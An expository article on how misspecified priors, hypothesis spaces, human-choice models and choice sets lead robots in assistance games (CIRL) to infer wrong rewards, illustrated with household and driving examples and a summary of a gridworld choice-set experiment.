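# Misspecified priors and hypothesis spaces in assistance games

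## Assistance games and the assumptions they rest on

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together towards the person's goal, which only the person knows. The machine, called a robot in the literature even when it is only software, is scored on how well that goal is achieved, and it has to work out the goal from what the person does. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the model to study how a machine could help someone who cannot write down everything they want, and whether such a machine would accept correction.

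*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition of an assistance game, which is also known by the paper's title, or CIRL for short. The paper starts with a problem with fixed objectives. A vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, the robot watches a person and infers the reward that would explain their behaviour, but the method assumes the person is an expert who acts as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible does a poor job of teaching the robot to make it. A better teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a better pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. In an assistance game, both teaching and asking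 can earn more reward.

To infer the person's goal, the robot assumes that the true goal is among those it considers and that its model of how the person chooses is correct. Misspecification occurs when the robot's assumptions differ from the truth in a way that its uncertainty does not cover.

### A kitchen after dinner

Suppose Maya has a household robot. On some evenings she deals with the dinner dishes herself while the robot watches, and on others she goes out and leaves them to the robot. The dishwasher is loud, and Maya wants either a clean kitchen or a quiet evening. She knows which she wants, but the robot does not.

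The reward parameter, θ, specifies what Maya wants, and the robot doesn't know its value. The robot's hypothesis space, Θ, is the set of values it considers possible. Each value is a candidate reward, and in this example there are two, "clean" and "quiet". The robot also starts with a prior, which assigns each candidate a probability before the robot has seen Maya do anything. Here the prior is 0.7 for clean and 0.3 for quiet. The table gives the reward for each way of handling the dishes. Its last two columns give the probability that Maya picks each option, based on a rule explained below.

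| Option | Reward if θ is "clean" | Reward if θ is "quiet" | Probability if "clean" | Probability if "quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the dishwasher | 2 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Wash by hand | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Leave until morning | 0 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.665 |

The full definition adds a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. At every step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. θ stays fixed in the basic game, but *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) let it change during the game.

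The shared reward gives the robot a reason to ask. With only its prior, the robot expects 1.4 points from running the dishwasher (0.7 × 2), 1 from washing by hand and 0.6 from leaving the dishes. So it runs the dishwasher, which has a 30% chance of being the worst choice. If it knew θ, it could collect 2 points every time. A truthful answer to "clean or quiet?" is therefore worth 0.6 points, and the robot should ask whenever interrupting Maya would reduce the shared reward by less than that. Maya also benefits from the robot's knowledge, so she has a reason to teach it. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, nobody has to write teaching or learning into the players' objectives.

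### One update in which the assumptions hold

To learn from watching Maya, the robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about how likely each of her actions is, given a reward. The model has to cover every candidate reward, including the false ones. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) stresses that the change in the robot's belief depends on the human's entire policy, so what an action reveals depends on what Maya would have done had she wanted something else.

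The robot must also assume a choice set, the options from which Maya picked. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes this as what the human could have done. The set is sometimes explicit, as when someone shows Maya two plans and asks which she prefers, but it is often implicit. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat pressing a robot's off switch as a choice between pressing it and doing nothing. If Maya presses it, the robot can infer that she would rather it stand still than continue what it was doing.

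The usual human model is the Boltzmann model, which describes a noisily rational person: someone who tends to pick better options, and slips more often when the options are close in value. For an option a from a choice set C,

P(a | θ, C) = exp(β × value of a under θ) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value of c under θ) over every c in C.

Psychologists and economists used models of this form long before roboticists did. The rationality coefficient, β, multiplies the value throughout, as it does in Jeon and colleagues, so a higher β means a more rational person. At β = 0, Maya picks at random and her choices give no evidence of what she wants. As β grows without limit, she picks only the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on what she could want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the same coefficient λ. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) and *Should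 Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), both discussed later, divide by β instead, so zero means a perfectly rational person and a β of 2 in those papers corresponds to 0.5 here.

Bayes' rule then combines the human model with the prior:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ, C) × P(θ) ÷ the sum of P(a | θ′, C) × P(θ′) over every candidate θ′ in Θ.

The result is the posterior, the robot's probabilities after it has seen the action. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the action given a candidate.

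Suppose β is 1, Maya does choose this way, and all three options are open to her. She leaves the dishes until morning. That choice had probability 0.665 under "quiet", and multiplying by the prior of 0.3 gives about 0.200. It had probability 0.090 under "clean", and multiplying by the prior of 0.7 gives about 0.063. Dividing each product by their sum gives a posterior of 0.76 for quiet and 0.24 for clean. When Maya next goes out, the robot expects 1.52 points from leaving the dishes and 0.48 from running the dishwasher, so one observation has reversed its decision. If she had washed up by hand, the robot would have learned nothing, because that option is equally likely under both candidates. Averaged over everything Maya might do, one evening of watching raises the robot's expected reward from 1.4 to about 1.67.

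Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the players' behaviour depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's posterior. This result makes the game much easier to solve, but it also means that an error in the posterior directly affects the robot's actions.

### Where error can enter

An assistance game rules out a wrong prior by definition. The reward parameter θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, so the true reward is always among the robot's candidates, and each candidate is the true one as often as the robot expects. A real robot gets its prior from an engineer or a dataset, and Maya's preferences were not drawn from that prior. Milli and colleagues consider it almost certain that a robot's models of things as complex as human preferences and behaviour will be incorrect. Bayes' rule combines a prior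 and a likelihood, and each can be wrong in two ways.

The true reward may have prior probability zero. Suppose Maya leaves the dishes overnight because electricity is cheaper in the morning, but "cheap power" is not in Θ. Leaving a hypothesis off the list amounts to giving it probability zero, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) point out in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such a hypothesis as "refuted from the beginning". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Even if Maya left the dishes every night for a year and the electricity tariff were pinned to the fridge, the probability of "cheap power" would stay at zero.

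The prior may instead give the true reward a probability that is positive but far too low. Suppose Maya wants quiet, and the robot starts with the probability of "quiet" at one in a thousand. Each evening she leaves the dishes multiplies the odds of quiet against clean by about 7.4 (0.665 ÷ 0.090), and each evening she runs the dishwasher divides them by the same amount. Because she wants quiet, she leaves the dishes much more often. At her typical mix of choices, the odds become even after about six evenings, which is also when the robot stops preferring the dishwasher. Starting from one in a million, this takes about twelve evenings. A low prior therefore delays learning, and the delay grows slowly as the prior shrinks, but until the robot learns, it acts on the wrong belief. This matters little if the result is six noisy evenings, but it matters much more if the robot does something irreversible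 on the first evening.

This is the argument for what the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. The rule needs care when θ is continuous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Any exact bias, including 0.5, then has probability zero, which does not seem incoherent. Such a person can still learn that the coin is close to fair, because every interval around 0.5 has positive probability. A robot with a continuous range of candidates must avoid a prior that assigns zero probability to an entire neighbourhood of the true value.

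The robot's model of the human may be wrong. If Maya's β is 1 and the robot assumes 3, one evening of unwashed dishes raises its probability for "quiet" from 0.3 to 0.994, when it should be 0.76. In effect, the robot counts one evening as three. The model's structure can also be wrong. Maya may have fallen asleep on the sofa, in which case the dishes are no evidence about θ, or she may have left them to make a point to the robot, which it could misread. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a game in which the human's actions work as a code, and finds that performance can be arbitrarily poor when the robot decodes them with a different scheme from the one the human uses.

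The last error is a wrong choice set, which Jeon and colleagues flag as a risk whenever the robot cannot observe the set. Suppose the dishwasher is broken and the robot doesn't know. Maya can only wash by hand or leave the dishes. If she leaves them, the correct posterior for "quiet" is 0.54, but the robot arrives at 0.76, as before. If she wants a clean kitchen, the error gets worse over many evenings. She washes by hand on about 73 evenings in 100, and the robot learns nothing from them because it still thinks she could have used the machine. On the other 27 she leaves the dishes, and the robot's belief in "quiet" rises. That belief can never fall, because the robot never sees a running dishwasher, the only observation that would count in favour of "clean". This happens even though the true reward was on the robot's list from the start with a prior of 0.7.

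That limits a reassuring result. Milli and colleagues rely on a standard theorem that the robot's average estimate of θ converges to the truth as observations accumulate, provided the prior gives the truth some weight. The theorem also requires a correct likelihood. If the robot's model of Maya is bad enough, the robot can still come to favor a false reward, even when its prior gives the true one some weight.

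### Which candidate is right, and whether any is

A robot that gives clean and quiet a probability of 0.5 each is certain that one of the two is right, even though it is as uncertain as it can be about which. The probabilities of the candidates in Θ must add up to one, so no observation can lower all of them at once.

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the difference with a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes carry it in a kitchen that takes the proper precautions and 20% in one that does not. She orders five dishes and all five test positive. If she began with even odds, Bayes' rule now favours the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to one. But even in a careless kitchen, the probability of five positives was only 0.00032, and the inspector reasonably wonders whether something has contaminated her test strips. Her hypotheses did not include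 that possibility, and she could not have detected it from the ratio between them.

Considering more candidate goals makes it more likely that the person's true goal is among them. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the building game Minecraft that handles more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier work had handled around ten or fewer. But each of those goals is a target arrangement of blocks, which cannot capture the goal of a player who mostly wanted to spend the afternoon building. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more general concern, which is that assistance games model uncertainty about which utility function a person has but assume that a utility function is the right way to represent what people value.

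Philosophers of science represent the remaining doubt with a catch-all hypothesis, which means only "none of the ones listed". It fits awkwardly into Bayes' rule. It gives no definite probability for Maya leaving the dishes, so the robot has no likelihood to multiply by, and Wenmackers and Romeijn cite an earlier proposal by Abner Shimony to give it no numerical prior either. The catch-all also creates a practical problem in an assistance game. The robot could use either "clean" or "quiet" to decide what to do with the dishes, but if it came to believe "neither", it would have no reward to maximise, and its designers would have to decide separately what it should do.

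## What the robot comes to believe when the true reward is not among its candidates

If the true reward is missing from Θ, the robot must divide all of its belief among false candidates. It shifts belief toward the candidates that best predict what the human does, but a candidate can predict fairly well and still lead the robot to the wrong action.

Suppose a robot watches which routes Maya drives to work so that it can later drive her itself. She wants a quiet drive and doesn't care how long it takes. The robot considers only two candidates, "wants speed" and "wants slowness", with a prior of 0.5 each. On most mornings she can take a fast, loud road or a slow, quiet one. Her choices are partly random, and she takes the slow road on 7 of these mornings in 10. The table shows the actual probability that she takes the slow road and the probability under each candidate. The second row is for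 days when roadworks make the slow road the loud one.

| Roads on offer | Maya takes the slow road | Prediction of "wants slowness" | Prediction of "wants speed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and quiet, or fast and loud | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Slow and loud, or fast and quiet | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each slow trip multiplies the odds of slowness against speed by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and each fast trip divides them by 9. After ten ordinary mornings, with seven slow trips and three fast ones, the odds are 9^4, or 6,561 to 1, in favor of slowness, a probability of 0.9998.

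When the roadworks begin and the robot starts driving, it wrongly picks the slow, loud road, and it will do so every day. It has almost no reason to ask Maya first whether she wants speed or slowness, because it already gives slowness a probability of 0.9998. Neither answer would be true anyway. The chance that the robot would not favour slowness after a hundred ordinary mornings is below one in ten thousand, so its mistake is not due to bad luck in the ten it saw.

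### The closest candidate wins

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a candidate's predictions are from the truth. If p gives the true probabilities of the options and q gives a candidate's predictions, then

D(p ‖ q) = the sum of p(x) × ln(p(x) ÷ q(x)) over every option x.

This is how far, on average, the candidate's log probability for what happens falls below the true log probability. It is zero when the candidate's predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. On ordinary mornings, the divergence for "wants slowness" is 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1), or 0.154 nats. For "wants speed" it is 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.9), or 1.03 nats.

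Bayes' rule adds up log likelihoods. Each trip raises or lowers the log odds of slowness against speed by ln 9. If Maya's choices are independent, the average change per trip approaches the difference between the two divergences, 0.88 nats, by the law of large numbers. Ten typical trips add 8.8 nats, which multiplies the odds by 6,561. A low prior for slowness would only delay the robot's growing confidence in it.

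Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which consists of the candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth. If the model is correct, this set contains only the true value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models too rich for a finite list of parameters. They showed that how fast the posterior closes in depends on how much prior probability lies near the closest candidate and on how complex the model is. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples with infinitely many candidates in which the result fails even though the prior puts some weight near the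 closest candidate.

### When two candidates are equally wrong

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an observer considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. Both are 0.144 nats from the truth, but an observer who starts at 50–50 is likely to become confident in one of them. The odds for the heads-heavy candidate are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails, and this difference fluctuates randomly. With 53 heads and 47 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the odds are already 729 to 1. The chance that the observer gives one candidate more than 99% is about 62% after 100 tosses and about 96% after 10,000. The favored candidate can change, because the lead keeps switching between heads and tails however long the tossing goes on.

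Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that with two equally wrong models and a lot of data, the posterior probability of the first model is equally likely to be close to one or close to zero. The philosopher Bengt Autzen considers this a defect of Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (2017), he argues that the two models' probabilities should each approach one half, since the evidence supports both models equally.

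The robot in Maya's car has the same problem if ordinary mornings and roadworks are equally common. She then takes the slow road half the time, so the two candidates fit her choices equally well overall. The robot would be nearly certain for a while that she wants to go slowly, and later nearly certain that she wants to go fast.

Autzen finds Bayesian inference much more benign when one of two false models is closer to the truth, because the posterior then settles on that model. That seems right if the aim is to choose the better predictor, but the settled case can be worse for a robot that has to act. On ordinary mornings "wants slowness" is clearly the closer model, so the robot's belief stays settled on it, and nothing in the robot's behaviour would warn Maya before the roadworks start.

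### More data, the same error

After a hundred ordinary mornings with seventy slow trips, the odds for slowness are 9^40, or roughly 10^38 to 1. Yet that candidate still gives a slow trip a probability of 0.9, when the true figure is 0.7 and will fall to 0.3 once the roadworks begin. As with the food inspector's two kitchens, the odds only compare the candidates with each other, and extra trips make that comparison more decisive. The same happens with continuous parameters. Bochkina's (2022) *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* reviews results showing that, when the model is misspecified, the posterior's variance does not match the smallest variance an unbiased estimate could have, so a narrow posterior is poor evidence of an accurate one.

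The accumulated confidence also makes the robot slow to revise its belief. If Maya kept driving through the roadworks herself, her choices would now favour speed, but after a hundred ordinary mornings it would take about a hundred mornings of roadworks to bring the odds back to even. If the robot drives instead, it sees none of her choices and its belief does not change.

A robot may also influence which choices it sees, and so collect evidence for what it already believes. Imagine that it picks the side of town to drive through and Maya, who wants quiet, picks the road. The quiet roads are slow in the west and fast in the east, and traffic on every road moves faster in the east. If the robot believes Maya prefers slow driving, it goes west, where she picks slow roads because they are quiet and so seems to confirm its belief. If it believes she prefers fast driving, it goes east, where she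 seems to confirm that instead by picking the quiet, fast roads.

Economists have studied this kind of trap in detail, and *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews the theory for single learners and for games. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) examines a learner whose actions affect the data. It proves that if the learner settles on an action, that action must be a best response to every belief that puts all its weight on the candidates closest to the data the action generates. If the action is strictly better than the alternatives under all those candidates, then for some starting beliefs the learner settles on it with probability arbitrarily close to one. This learner's reward depends on outcomes it can see, while the robot never observes Maya's reward, so the robot has even less chance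 of noticing its mistake.

### When the closest candidate is good enough

A false candidate does no harm if it ranks the available actions in the same order as the true reward. A robot that believes "wants slowness" chooses correctly every day until the roadworks begin. If the slow roads in Maya's town were always the quiet ones, the robot would never make a mistake.

A false model can still give the right answer if its error lies in a part that doesn't matter for the purpose. Statisticians rely on this more than it might seem. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone who fits a curve assuming normally distributed noise can still recover the right curve when the noise has another distribution.

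*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for rewards. The method assumes a noisily rational expert with a particular β. An expert with a different β behaves exactly like one with the assumed β and a rescaled reward, because only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour. More generally, if some nearby reward explains what the expert does, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour would allow. The result excludes experts who never make mistakes, because the method relies on noise to tell rewards apart.

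But a small divergence does not by itself make a candidate safe. Suppose the robot had a third candidate, "wants quiet", but overestimated how consistently Maya chooses, so that this candidate predicted the quiet road with probability 0.9. On ordinary mornings it would make the same predictions as "wants slowness", so it would also be 0.154 nats from the truth. A robot that acted on "wants quiet" would take Maya down the quiet road whether or not there were roadworks, so it would still be useful to her when the map changed, unlike a robot that acted on "wants slowness".

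Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward can reverse people's average preference between two groups of answers. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual choice model, Bradley–Terry, is the Boltzmann model with two options. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a and b in one group and c and d in the other. People choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% and c over b 64%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The log odds of people's choices, averaged over pairs with one answer from each group, favour the first group, but the closest Bradley–Terry reward gives that group the lower average score. Because the example is constructed, it doesn't show how often this happens with real preferences.

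### Predicting people and learning what they value

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans warned that inverse reinforcement learning is open to this problem because nobody observes a person's values directly. An algorithm judged only on how well it predicts actions can infer the wrong values while its predictions look accurate. They discuss errors about a person's available actions, knowledge and plans. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew the opening hours may infer that they wanted a walk.

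In a small simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she leaves it until the last possible day. One model assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to the finished task being worth less to her than the effort of doing it. When she completes the task on the last day, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because it now attributes her whole record to noise. A second model allows that Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives immediate effort too much weight compared with later effort. This model never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. Both models could represent the task's true value throughout, but the first had no explanation other than noise for why a person who cares would wait.

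Long plans make the problem harder. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all of them right, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that a few small mistakes about how the plan works would bring it below 99%. Bayes' rule tolerates somewhat more error than a count of correct predictions, because it scores the probabilities each model assigns. If the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 each day, the goal model still scores higher if it gives the person's actual behaviour at least about 0.95 each day. That still doesn't leave much room for error in a model of someone's plans over three months.

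Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect a closer look to distinguish people who work towards a goal from people who enjoy the work, since the two groups go about it differently. But a theory can be right about the underlying structure and still predict less well than a simpler one. They mention a precedent from language modelling, where models built on grammatical trees predicted the next word less well than simpler models that ignored grammar.

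Steinhardt and Evans's last example is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. Still, most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. If this is right, even knowing what Bob would do in every situation would not reveal what he values. Steinhardt and Evans mention the proposal to give more weight to choices that people make after long reflection, but they consider it hard to turn this into a safe and workable algorithm.

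### Statistical remedies and their limits

The most direct safeguard is a predictive check, which tests whether the winning candidate could plausibly have produced the data. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, a 2026 article on drug trials, recommends such checks because a wrong model can make a posterior overconfident. If "wants slowness" were true, the probability that Maya would take the slow road on seven or fewer mornings out of ten would be 0.07, so that result would be only weak evidence against it. The probability of seventy or fewer out of a hundred would be about one in 40 million. Checking the extra data that made the robot so confident would therefore also reveal the misfit. A robot arm described later applies a similar idea to people's physical corrections.

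This kind of check can only find errors that affect the predictions. If Maya were more consistent and took the slow, quiet road on 90% of ordinary mornings, "wants slowness" would predict her choices perfectly, with zero divergence from the truth, and no test on ordinary mornings could detect the error. The robot would need to see her choose during roadworks, or ask her what she would do then.

Another remedy is to make the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

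tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the robot ignores the data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple problem in which an η between these values helps a great deal. They generated noisy points around a flat line, but placed about half of the points at a single spot on the line, with no noise. The model assumed equal noise everywhere. The flat line was among the candidates and had substantial prior probability, yet as the data grew, the ordinary posterior moved towards ever more complicated curves that predicted badly. So in practice the posterior can fail to settle on the closest candidate. Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data by checking how well the posterior at each stage predicts the next point. With 100 points in one version of the problem, it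 chose about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly worse than ordinary Bayes. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) likewise finds that with a correct linear model, tempering neither improves nor damages the main worst-case guarantee.

Tempering would only delay the robot's mistake about Maya. With η = 0.25, the odds for slowness after ten mornings are 9 to 1 instead of 6,561 to 1, but they reach 6,561 to 1 after forty. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that when one candidate is closest, a tempered posterior eventually becomes as certain as an ordinary one. SafeBayes would probably not choose a low η for this robot, because it does so when the posterior fails to concentrate, and the robot's posterior concentrates on the wrong reward within days.

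Huggins and Miller study an alternative called bagging. The robot draws many new sets of ten trips from the ten it observed, with repeats allowed, computes a posterior for each set and averages them. For Maya's ten mornings, this lowers the probability of slowness from 0.9998 to about 0.90. Bagging works best when two candidates are equally close to the truth. Suitably small resamples then bring the average probability of each to one half, the result Autzen favors. When one candidate is clearly closer, its average probability still approaches one as the number of trips grows.

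Bervoets and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. After each observation, the learner moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian update, and the steps get smaller over time. In the long run, its beliefs form the mixture of candidates that best predicts the data. For Maya's ordinary mornings, that mixture is 0.75 for slowness and 0.25 for speed, which gives the slow road its true probability of 0.7. The robot would still take the slow, loud road during the roadworks, because slowness remains the more probable candidate. But a belief that stays at 0.75 after hundreds of trips is a sign that the candidates are wrong, and Bervoets and colleagues suggest using it as a test. The remaining uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to ask Maya. However, in one of their examples, ordinary Bayes learns the true state, while the cautious learner gives it a probability of only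 17/24.

All of these methods change how much the robot trusts its candidates, but none of them adds "wants quiet" to the list. Some recent work looks for extra information about the reward instead. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards researchers already know, and training a system to map behaviour directly to rewards. This avoids assuming a particular model of human choice, but a system that had never seen anyone who wanted quiet might well mistake Maya for someone who likes driving slowly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot explain in plain language what it thinks the person wants, so the person can give new demonstrations where the explanation is wrong. Maya could then object before the roadworks began. But the robot could learn from her objection only if noise were already among the features it can use to describe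 routes, and the method assumes that someone has supplied those features in advance.

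## A wrong guess about the options the human had

Freedman, Shah and Dragan open *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* with the example of a shop that sells two packs of peanuts. One is cheap and has dull packaging. The other is expensive, has flashy packaging and contains fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

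The mistake comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums exp(β × value) over every option in the choice set. Suppose a shopper buys the flashy pack, and the robot gives a prior of 0.5 to each of two candidates, "wants value" and "wants flash". Each candidate gives 2 points to the pack it favours and 0 to the other, and β is 1. The numerator for the flashy pack is 1 under "wants value" and 7.39 under "wants flash". If the robot knows that she saw only that pack, the denominator equals the numerator, so the purchase has probability 1 under both candidates and the robot correctly learns nothing. If it wrongly assumes she saw both packs, the denominator is 8.39 under both candidates. The purchase then has probability 0.12 under "wants value" and 0.88 under "wants flash", so the robot's belief in "wants flash" rises to 0.88. After five such purchases, the robot's odds in favour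 of "wants flash" are about 22,000 to 1, although they should still be even.

### From choices to rewards

Freedman and colleagues use a framework that Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational implicit choice. It treats many kinds of behaviour as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. Rewards apply to what the robot does, so the framework also needs a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions). If an option corresponds to several possible trajectories, its value in the Boltzmann formula is the average of their rewards.

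If someone pushes a robot arm, for example, the choice set contains every push they could have made, and ψ gives the path each push would have produced. Even a neat row of shoes by the door is evidence, because someone could have left them lying around.

When someone demonstrates a task, the robot usually assumes they could have shown any trajectory. Jeon and colleagues point out that this lets a person choose from far more options than anyone could list, but the robot may be wrong about which options the person had.

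### Five ways to be wrong

The robot can easily detect a wrong choice set when the human picks an option the robot thought was unavailable. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe default behaviour. They study the harder cases, in which the human's choice is also in the robot's assumed set. They sort these cases by how the assumed set overlaps with the real one, and by whether the human could have picked the best option, meaning the one with the highest true reward in either set. The last two columns of the table give results from the experiment described below.

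| Class | The robot's assumed set | Was the best option open to the human? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Adds options the human lacked | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Adds options the human lacked | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

There is no B1, because if the robot only leaves options out, everything in its set was open to the human.

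The class of error depends on the two sets and on what the human wants. When Maya's dishwasher was broken and the robot didn't know, the robot's set was too large. If she wanted a quiet evening, her best option was to leave the dishes, which she could do, so the error was A2. If she wanted a clean kitchen, her best option would have been the dishwasher, which she couldn't use, so the error was B2. A robot that doesn't know her goal can't tell which error it is making.

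### The gridworld experiment

Freedman and colleagues first presented their experiment at a 2020 workshop. The experiment used four simulated maps of 20 × 20 squares, with the start in the top-left corner and a goal in the bottom-right. The robot moved one square at a time, including diagonally, until it reached the goal or had taken 35 steps. Its reward depended on how much lava it crossed, whether it reached the goal and how many steps it took. The robot was given the weight on the goal and had a uniform prior over the other two weights. The true reward was always among its candidates.

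For each map, the researchers collected every route that would be best under at least one candidate reward. From this collection, they randomly drew six pairs of choice sets per class on each map, for a total of 24 cases per class. A simulated human demonstrated the best route in their own set. One simulated robot updated its beliefs using the human's real set, and another used the wrong set. Each robot then planned the best route for its average estimate of the reward.

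Regret is the true reward earned by the robot with the correct set minus the true reward earned by the robot with the wrong set. It measures only the damage done by the wrong set, and is negative when the wrong set happens to lead to a better route. The researchers also measured entropy, which is higher when a belief is more spread out. A positive entropy change means the wrong set made the robot overconfident.

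The mean entropy change was +0.256 for A1 and −0.256 for A2, so leaving out real options tended to make the robot overconfident and adding false ones tended to make it underconfident. The median regret was zero in every class, because a wrong set of options often changed the robot's beliefs without changing its route. But the largest regret in B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.17 in A3 and 1.64 in B2. That one case contributes half of B3's mean, so the experiment shows that B3 errors can cause very large regret but gives little evidence of how often they do.

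Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets don't realistically represent what people overlook, so they tested one plausible human bias on a fifth map. The simulated human considered only routes that end at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean "end". The robot's set also included a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. Because the human never considered that route, they demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot was less confident than it should have been (the entropy change was −0.614), but it still chose a bad route, with a regret of 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average.

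### How the robot learns the opposite of the truth

Freedman and colleagues explain the B3 result with the example of a human who dislikes both lava and long journeys. Only two routes are available, and both are long and cross a lot of lava. The human demonstrates the one with slightly less lava.

The robot doesn't know about the route the human rejected. It knows of several shorter routes with less lava, and it wrongly assumes that the human could have shown them. Among the routes in the robot's set, the demonstrated route is the longest and has the most lava. A reward that favours both lava and long journeys best explains this choice, so the robot considers this reward the most likely, although it is the exact opposite of the true one. A robot that acts on this belief will look for lava and stay in it.

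If the robot's set had also included the rejected route, the error would have been B2. The robot could then have seen that the human avoided the route with the most lava. In the paper's B2 example, the robot correctly infers that lava is bad but still believes the human likes long journeys, because its set contains shorter routes with the same amount of lava.

Freedman and colleagues say that if the human had more than one option, the human's choice can be the worst in the robot's set only in B3. The condition matters because the peanut shopper, a B2 case, had only one option. The robot's set also included a better one, so her purchase was the worst in that set, and the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

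### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that some choice-set errors do no harm on average. Suppose the human would pick the same option from either of two choice sets, X and Y. If the human has X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is the reward from reasoning with X minus the reward from reasoning with Y. If the human has Y and the robot assumes X, the robot sees the same choice, so the regret is the same difference with its sign reversed. If both situations are equally likely, the two regrets cancel. This holds for every such pair, so the expected regret is zero. The same argument works for entropy change.

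Swapping the sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error, which is why the A1 and A2 results mirror each other. They match too exactly to come from separate random draws, so the two rows presumably use the same pairs of sets with the roles exchanged. Swapping an A3 pair gives another A3 pair, and the mean regret of −0.001 for A3 also fits the theorem.

Both assumptions are doubtful outside the experiment. In the A classes, a perfectly rational human picks the same option from both sets, because the best option is in both. In the B classes, they would have picked something better from the robot's set. But a noisily rational human's choice depends on the other options even in the A classes. Real errors are also unlikely to balance out, because robots usually assume that people can do anything, while people overlook options and lack skills. If nearly all errors make the robot's set too large, few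 errors in the other direction can cancel them.

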